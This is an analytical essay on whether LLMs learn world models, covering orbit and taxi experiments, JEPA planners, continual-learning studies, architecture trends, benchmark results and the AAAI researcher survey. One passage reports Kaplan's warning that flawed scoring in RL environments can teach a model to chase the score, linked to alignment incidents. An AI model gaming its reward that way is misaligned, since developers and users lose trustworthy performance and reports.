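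What the network learned depended on how much of the orbit it was given. With 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). Two positions are enough to determine the planet's location and velocity, which are all one needs to apply Newton's law.

The network with the longer window predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Training for prediction therefore produced Kepler's description, and Liu's team got Newton's only by choosing a window they already knew would suit his law. A JEPA also learns by prediction, so it could likewise settle on a useful curve. Liu's team studied orbits around a single star of fixed mass, an easier problem than the one Vafa's team set.

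### The same questions for full-size LLMs

Vafa's team ran a small version of the orbit test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. For one planet and one sun, the law has a single unknown constant, so a model that recognised the numbers as gravity could have worked out all the missing values from one known force. The models did not recognise them, but the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt did not suggest looking for a physical law.

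Newer LLMs can write their world models as programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared formal models of games written by five LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with reference models. Only 28 of the 134 formal models that ran had exactly the same structure as the reference, and the LLMs mostly erred by adding structure. Where all five LLMs departed from the reference on the same game, the researchers suspect that the game allows several reasonable descriptions. Inconsistency is a clearer problem. With identical prompts and randomness set to zero, only 4 of 45 combinations of LLM and game matched the reference in all three runs.

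*World Agent* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running as events changed it. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking what caused what. Both studies fit the pattern in Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3, where an LLM does well in a small world with clear rules. The two studies suggest that LLMs are less reliable when they must decide for themselves which features of a situation matter.

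### Predictors trained on images and video

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) presents a small JEPA that turns each camera image into 192 numbers and learns to predict the next image's numbers from the current ones and an action. Earlier JEPAs needed complicated safeguards against collapse. LeWorldModel's training objective has only two terms, compared with seven in the closest earlier method. One is the prediction error, and the other is a penalty that keeps the representations spread out in a bell curve along 1,024 randomly chosen directions. The model trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

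To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, imagines the results of many random action sequences, and repeatedly samples new sequences around the best ones. The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks:

- On pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the closest earlier method.
- On moving a two-jointed arm to a target, it also beat both rival JEPAs.
- On moving a cube with a robot arm, it did slightly worse than DINO-WM, whose image encoder had already trained on about 124 million pictures.
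- On moving between two rooms, the simplest task, it did worse than both rivals, perhaps because such a simple world does not fill a bell curve in 192 dimensions.

It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in under a second, which matters for robots that have to react.

LeCun's criticism that errors accumulate in LLMs also applies to this planner, because it predicts each imagined state from the previous one. The planner reduces this error by replanning after the first few actions, much as an LLM agent runs its code before writing more. LeWorldModel plans only over short horizons, and the paper leaves hierarchical planning to future work. Pictures reconstructed from its imagined states showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve details such as the angle of the robot's gripper, which a robot may need to pick something up.

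Maes's team also measured surprise, the gap between a network's prediction and what happens, using a method borrowed from psychologists who study infants. LeWorldModel's surprise jumped when an object teleported, but rose much less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues had reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned this kind of intuitive physics from natural video. In their tests, networks that predicted pixels and LLMs that accepted video scored closer to chance. Those LLMs are now nearly two years old, and the comparison was uneven because the researchers could read V-JEPA's prediction error directly, while the LLMs had to answer in words.

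V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the approach so far. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 identified the action in short clips 77.3% of the time on one standard benchmark. On another, which tests predictions of what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of whether the right answer is among the network's top five guesses. LeCun's programme is supposed to supply this ability to anticipate, although human behaviour is hard to predict.

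The robot planning in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) needed little robot data and no rewards or training on the particular task. However, the paper specifies that the planner worked "with given subgoals", so it did not have to choose them itself, which is the part of planning that LeCun's design leaves unsolved.

Language-based robot models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, are tested differently. They receive a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and must produce the movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations that come with instructions. Success rates from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable, and Maes's team did not include a language-based model in its comparison. A fair comparison would require giving both systems the same robot, the same hours of data and the same written instruction. Something would then have to translate the instruction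 into target states for the JEPA. The obvious candidate is an LLM, which would make the whole system version 4.

### Updating a model after release

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is the most direct test of the dispute over notes and weights. It applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open LLM with eight billion parameters. Two improve the text the model reads, four update all its weights, and two compress what it reads into small or temporary sets of weights. The best method depended on what changed.

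| What changed | Methods that improve the text | Methods that update all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | One gained almost 40% on the second task and lost nearly all of it during the third | Self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its previous self, finished at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts, but damaged facts that had not changed | RL learned some new facts without this damage; self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts |
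| Share price moves after company reports, year by year | Got worse on future years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, against 50% by chance; RL got worse |
| Linked actions in an email program | Raised success on three-step chains from 32% to 47% in a larger model | Raised it from 0 to 40% in the smaller model |

The researchers conclude that methods which only edit prompts are insufficient in most of these situations. This supports Sutton and Byrnes, but less than it seems to. At 20 tokens each, 500 changed facts would take up about 10,000 tokens, or 1% of a million-token context window. None of the eight methods simply keeps and searches such a list, as an ordinary agent could. Notes also helped at every length in the email test, which the researchers consider the closest to real use. The weight updates in that test came from a stronger model's successful attempts,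 so they don't show a system learning from its own experience. Success fell towards zero for every method as the chains approached ten steps.

Another approach turns text into weights directly. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, trains a second network to read a document and produce a LoRA, a small add-on to an LLM's weights. With the LoRA, the LLM can answer questions about the document without having it in its context window. For example, a LoRA can adjust a 4,000-by-4,000 table of 16 million weights with the product of two tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold only 64,000 numbers. *vSFT* (2026) extends the idea to agents, whose weights change in response to a supervisor's spoken or written corrections.

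*Internalizer* (2026) applied the method to a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier target. With the add-on, the model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9% of the time when given the correct text so far, about 22 percentage points better than without it. The developers have not yet tested it on real tasks.

These add-ons contain only information from the document or the network that made them, so they mainly save space in the context window. They might still weaken Byrnes's objection about the order of a transformer's layers. A LoRA changes the lower layers too, so the second network could in principle add new ideas where the LLM needs them. Researchers could check this with Byrnes's test, by removing linear algebra from the training data of both networks.

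### Models that stop at a date in the past

Hassabis proposed a historical version of that test, training an LLM only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Telling a modern LLM to ignore later knowledge is unreliable, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so researchers have to train new models on old text.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Nature*, reports on a model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained on text from before 1900. Hla described to it experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.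 But it failed most of the time, and usually imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Nick Levine and colleagues trained the other model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing it on later inventions, including the helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Wrongly dated documents in the archives complicate such tests, because they sometimes let the model answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. Success on a later invention would therefore need careful checking before anyone could call it a discovery.

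Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects LLMs to keep failing. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they can generalise from many examples and deduce consequences from given axioms, but cannot do what Einstein did and invent new axioms when data are scarce. Zahavy proposes a physically consistent world model that also handles images and other senses. The argument is based on one historical case, not an experiment. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of both the taxi and the orbit studies, is less categorical. After an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature (张).

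### How far the results reach

| Experiment | Parameters | What the model had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | 15 million | Four simulated control tasks |
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | 109 million | Planets moving in two dimensions |
| Vafa and colleagues, taxis | Up to 1.5 billion | The streets of Manhattan |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | 8 billion, with one test at 32 billion | Changing facts, tasks and software |
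| Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie* | 13 billion | English text from before 1931 |

A small network's failure is weak evidence that a large one would fail. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports large gains on the taxi task from making the network deeper. The small networks in these experiments are also version 1 systems, and supporters of version 2 don't claim those are enough. Similarly, a JEPA's ability to push a block is almost no evidence about whether a hierarchy of JEPAs could plan a trip to Paris.

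These experiments also use unusually well-defined worlds. Manhattan's streets and Othello's board have a finite number of states, and each move has one result. Researchers can look for a map or a force inside a network because they already know the correct one. Nobody has an equivalent reference for running a company or choosing a research direction, so these methods can't yet show whether a large model understands such things or only predicts them well.

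A decisive experiment would have to train LeCun's design with as much computation as a leading LLM, or let a leading LLM update its own weights during months of real work. Both are possible but expensive. Hassabis's test is also limited by how much old text exists, which more money can't change. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, and its developers think they could collect more than a trillion, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens for each parameter, a trillion tokens suits a model of about 50 billion parameters. A trillion tokens is less than a tenth of the text used to train GPT-6 Astra, and a corpus that stopped in 1911 would be smaller still.

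## What the leading systems of 2026 are built from, and where they succeed and fail

All current frontier models use the transformer, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on automating AI research. The developers of the strongest commercial models publish long reports on testing them but say little about their design.

### Inside the networks

Engineers have changed the transformer a lot since 2017, mostly to save memory and computation. To produce each new token, a transformer uses numbers that it stored for every earlier token. If each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention mechanism) stores 256 bytes per token, a network with 80 layers of 64 heads needs 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a context of a million tokens. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set of stored numbers,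 which cuts the total to about 20 gigabytes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that this made long contexts practical but lowered quality, and that later variants recovered most of the quality while still using little memory.

Many networks also use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the network can hold far more parameters than it uses at once. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. Companies with closed models rarely publish such figures. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on the LessWrong forum thread backslashN's Shortform (2026), guesses from prices and hardware that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token. Nesov assumes the total is eight times that, which would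 be about 3.6 trillion.

Neither change takes a model out of version 2. Hybrid networks, which replace most attention layers with something cheaper, belong to version 3. A state-space or linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, in the simplest case by the rule

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t

where s is the summary, x is the new input, and A and B are learned weights. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets. But a fixed summary can't hold every detail of a long document, so designers keep some ordinary attention for looking things up. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has one for every three linear ones. The record of these hybrids is mixed. The Chinese company MiniMax built MiniMax-01 mostly from linear attention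 in January 2025, then went back to full attention for M2 in October because it did not yet trust the cheaper kind on hard reasoning.

Diffusion language models instead change the order in which text is written. They start with a block of blanks or random tokens and improve all of it over several passes, so they can revise an early word after seeing a later one. One premise of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, that a model can't take back a wrong token, therefore doesn't apply to them. Google showed an experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. These models still predict tokens, so version 3 fits them best too. If a hybrid or diffusion model took the lead next year, its developers would probably still pretrain it on text, apply RL and give it tools, and most people would still call it an LLM.

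Companies seldom say how much of their training goes to RL. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million it had spent on computation for the base model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, half a year after R1, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much computation as pretraining. The two companies may not count in the same way, but RL clearly went from a small part of training to a major one very quickly. Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring.

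### What drove the gains

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose team published the 2020 scaling laws, released the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1. He did so in a post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), responding to a similar release from OpenAI. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train.

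That figure includes RL, as backslashN notes. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so many of this year's Claude models used less than five times as much. Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. He means that the size of a single training run no longer indicates how good the model will be.

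The losses show why. The table sets them beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
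| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1's capability score is 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The difference is reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Losses are comparable only within a company, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure them on different text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the capability scores come from different test settings. Neither problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

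OpenAI's longer series shows the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Since April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of RL.

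Pretraining also improved for reasons other than size. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports the study by Patel and Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a network, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. To reach the same score, a model needed 12 times less computation with the newest data than with the oldest. Newer recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

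Patel and Han found the two kinds of gain mostly independent. A better recipe did not depend on a particular collection of text, and adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. When they measured both changes together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, compared with the 44 times one would get by multiplying the separate gains.

This finding is about small models. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's figure. A small network has no capacity to waste on junk, so careful data filtering helps it most, while many changes to the network help only at a scale where training would otherwise become unstable or run out of memory. Patel and Han think the work on network design was valuable mainly because it made much larger amounts of computation usable. The result also depends on the choice of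 tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the Reddit-linked web pages of 2019, probably because the tests cover little of what the Pile contains.

Millidge (2025), chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, reaches a similar view from larger models in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge says Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, which is about two years older and much weaker, and attributes the difference to data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer, since better data could account for most of it.

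Version 1 is the wrong description of what happened, because companies made progress by improving the training text and then adding a second kind of training. If larger pretrained transformers had driven progress instead, o1 would have scored about the same as GPT-4o, and the best models of 2026 would have needed far more computation than those of 2023.

Pretraining still matters. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Some recent evidence supports him. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Anthropic's fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 in June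 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.225.

The cause of OpenAI's jump is uncertain. gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep part of the curve will not last. Toby Ord suspects that the jump is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Progress on capability scores has sped up much less than the fall in loss, which again suggests that the two are only loosely connected.

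### Proofs and benchmarks

In 2026, AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth in three dimensions. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model with the same pretraining, solved it.

The other is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a 76,000-line version followed within days. Alpöge guided the approach, but by the end Claude was well ahead of him.

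These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that errors must accumulate until a long answer fails. One wrong step anywhere in those 76,000 lines would have invalidated the proof, but Lean rejects a bad step as soon as it appears, so Claude could try again.

Other tests measure different things, and the scores vary widely.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of original problems, some at research level, whose answers a program can check. Models reached 94% by September, far above most forecasts, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. A change can pass every automatic test and still fail, for instance because it repeats code the project already has. ARC-AGI-3 uses the games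 without instructions described earlier, and rewards the efficient learning that Chollet regards as intelligence. Its predecessors used static puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

| Test | Best result | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% (GPT-6 Astra, with a harness that kept its reasoning) | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in few moves |
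| FrontierMath | 94% | Find the answer to an original mathematics problem |
| Simulated humanoid | 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Control a robot body in ten tasks |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Write a change that a software maintainer would accept |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | Finish the work without help |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because nobody has matched the tests for difficulty. Ease of checking does not fully explain them either. A simulator can detect that a robot has fallen as easily as a program can compare two numbers, yet the robot scores are much lower. An accurate check makes progress possible, but developers still have to train the model on the task, and the model needs some competence to start from. Strengths can differ even between two kinds of checkable work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that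 in September GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

### Physical work

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is remarkable for a model trained mainly on text. But a simulator leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn joints, slippery packaging and people walking past, and a robot that fails about four times in ten would be too unreliable to work in a kitchen.

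Specialised models do better on narrower jobs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that is the rate per part, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would leave 20 errors for someone to deal with. The demonstration covers one kind of task, in a place designed to be predictable.

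Google DeepMind built the first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by adding movements as an output of Gemini 2.0. A descendant of a language model is therefore handling real objects in a factory, while the published robot results for V-JEPA 2 come from laboratories. This is awkward for LeCun, though he can reply that a factory line needs little planning and that the difference between the two designs would show in a household. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question, because nobody has put both designs through the same physical test.

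### Work with no answer key

Language models do best on experiments that someone else has defined. Before each release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97% of the available improvement in performance. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

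Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in a wrong direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is more informative than the level, because the researchers selected moments when the human choice was poor, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic still sees large gaps in choosing goals, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods and architectures can close them.

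AI systems appear less capable in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmark scores imply AI can handle with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the length implied by benchmarks is 33 times the length in OpenAI's figures and 41 times the length in Google's.

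Some of that gap may reflect missing context. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions, while a task inside a company depends on things colleagues know but never wrote down. Better notes could narrow this part of the gap without any new kind of learning. Naam also estimates the benchmark lengths from an index of other tests, which adds error, and METR's evaluators have trouble measuring them directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, a factor of 33 is too large for measurement error alone to explain, and according to Naam the gap is growing.

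Success on checkable problems shows that the networks can follow very long chains of reasoning and find things that experts had missed, which rules out some of the stronger claims about what LLMs could never do. It also speeds up AI research, because much of that work can be scored. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would do the work of a manager or a nurse, where feedback comes late and people disagree about what counts as good.

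Developers can't close the gap just by applying more RL. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a flaw in even one environment's scoring can teach a model to chase the score, and he links some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents to such flaws. But Millidge told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that skills from RL already generalise in practice. He thinks it unlikely, though possible, that AI will excel at whatever people turn into a training environment and remain stuck at everything else. In the same conversation John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on training ChatGPT, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He said each model catches up with people in some areas, and its weakest skills then hold back the whole job.

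### Learning between releases

The leading models store what they learn during use in notes, and their weights change only when the developer updates them. Since June, Anthropic has released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 after further pretraining, not a new network. If so, Anthropic already practises a slow, central form of continual learning, in which it continues training one model for months and then releases the updated model to customers.

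Such frequent releases support the argument that notes are enough, since an agent's notes have to last a few months at most before a better model can take them over. The releases don't answer Byrnes's and Sutton's complaint, because the developer decides what the model is trained on between releases. Fable 5.2 may be better at mathematics than Fable 5.1, but it lacks what a copy of Fable 5.1 learned at a particular firm unless the firm hands over the notes.

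## What researchers say in surveys and public statements

Critics of LLMs often cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in March 2025, and hardly any other survey has asked researchers what kind of system AGI will be. Leaders of AI companies and inventors of the transformer have also said publicly what they think is missing, and several expect that something beyond today's models will be needed. Neither the survey nor the statements mean much unless the reader knows which version of the question each person was answering.

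### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president, recruited 24 experienced researchers to study 17 topics, and the society's staff sent AAAI members a questionnaire on those topics. AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people responded. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, and about a fifth were students. Just over half lived in North America. The respondents volunteered, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers or even of AAAI's members.

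In the AGI chapter of AAAI's report, 76% of survey respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. In its commentary, AAAI took this as a sign of doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient. That is a broader claim, because a researcher could believe that a larger GPT-4 would never be AGI but that the same paradigm, with a few improvements, would produce it.

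The 76% who doubted scaling are probably not 76% of all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (systems with a physical body). Percentages in the ethics section, such as 49.38%, 60.62% and 71.88%, match 79, 97 and 115 people out of 160, which suggests that 160 people answered those questions. If as many people answered the AGI questions as those on reasoning, about 260 answered and about 200 doubted scaling. If as few answered as for embodied AI, about 147 answered and 112 doubted it. Even then, random error would be only about seven percentage points, so doubters were clearly a majority among the kind of people who took part.

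The participants' backgrounds are harder to establish. AAAI dates from 1979, when most AI research was symbolic, meaning that it relied on logic, explicit rules and search, so its members may be unusually sceptical of neural networks. The largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants in October 2023, provides some evidence against this. It found that people who had published at AAAI's conference and three other venues new to the survey held similar opinions to those who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences. But that survey dealt mostly with dates and risks, and its participants were published authors, who may differ from AAAI's members.

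Respondents also estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques that a system would need for human-level reasoning. About 62% said at least half, including 25% who said three-quarters or more, while 38% said a quarter or less. Only people who chose the reasoning questions answered this one, so the 62% is roughly 160 people.

The meaning of "half of a system" is unclear here. When Claude writes a proof and Lean checks it, the neural network chooses all the steps and the symbolic program does all the checking. Someone counting by function might call that system half symbolic, and version 2 would already qualify. Respondents did not define reasoning strictly either, since only 24% said it must use a formal system and solver and 37% said its results must be guaranteed correct. Their answers show sympathy for Marcus's side of the argument, but many respondents might accept an LLM with a proof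 checker as the hybrid they had in mind.

### How "current AI approaches" became "LLMs"

The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs. In early 2025 it could have included image generators, robots trained by RL, and systems such as AlphaProof. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the phrase with "LLMs", reporting that 76% of the 475 researchers doubted that scaling up LLMs would achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, although the article refers to existing AI systems.

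Other outlets changed a different part of the finding. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described scaling as adding computing power and data to current models, which is probably what many respondents had in mind. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* kept AAAI's phrase for scaling but reported that it "will not be sufficient". That is a stronger claim than "unlikely", since someone who considers an outcome unlikely might still give it a 20% chance.

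AAAI's wording fits several versions of the question:

- A respondent who thought of scaling as larger pretraining runs was rejecting version 1.
- One who had followed OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, might have included more RL and rejected version 2 as well.
- Anyone who expected AGI to need a new idea, such as weights that update in use, could have called scaling unlikely to succeed while expecting version 3 or 4, both of which can contain an LLM.

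Hassabis would probably have been among the 76%, alongside LeCun, though only LeCun calls LLMs a dead end. The question also leaves out the possibility that LLMs will design or write the system that becomes transformative AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether scaling will keep improving AI, and the second is whether those improvements will add up to general intelligence. AAAI asked about the second, but Live Science explained the answer mainly in terms of the first, citing benchmark scores that had levelled off and the fact that GPT-5 had not yet appeared. GPT-5 came out a few months later, in August 2025.

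Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to AAAI's report, told Live Science that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He was largely right about pretraining, but reinforcement learning made the models much more capable in the same period.

Russell also gave a reason to think scaling could never be enough. He said today's systems are large feedforward circuits, which pass signals once from input to output. Such a circuit can follow only as many dependent steps as it has layers, so it may need to be enormous to represent even a simple concept approximately. Russell's example was Go, in which ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs. A player can judge whether a large group of stones is safe by following the connected stones to the end of the group. A circuit of fixed depth has to approximate that rule from many examples,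 and an opponent can build a shape the examples did not cover.

The argument is strong against version 1, in which a transformer answers in one pass. It is weaker against version 2, because written reasoning supplies the missing loop, and the argument becomes a claim about how much data a model needs to learn a rule.

AAAI's report is less conclusive than the headlines. Its chapter on reasoning lists, as an unanswered question, whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods. Live Science also reported that respondents were excited about combining reasoning models with other machine-learning systems, an approach that fits version 2 or 4.

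### What other surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions several hundred experts about AI roughly once a month. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the method. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, and the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The panel's questions fall into five categories, none of which is architecture: inputs to AI, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios.

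LEAP came closest to the subject in August and September 2025, when it asked its experts to predict what share of them would, by the end of 2030, consider each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts.

| Weakness | Median forecast of the share who will call it serious | Range of the middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
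| Metacognition (knowing what one does not know, and guiding one's own learning) | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows resembles Byrnes's distinction between storing information and learning. Experts expected developers to solve memory, with many expecting them to use databases and longer-lasting contexts, but thought that systems would still struggle to guide how they acquire skills. Several forecasters grouped continual learning with metacognition and called it the main unsolved problem.

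In their written reasons, experts who expected few serious limitations thought that more computing power, parameters and data would be enough. Those who expected many limitations argued that the weaknesses were linked and that "we need entirely new architectures". Some of them predicted that AI would become superhuman in closed, formal subjects such as mathematics and programming, but would need a breakthrough to reason about the messy open world. The results of 2026 fit the first part of that prediction well, and the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work gives some support to the second.

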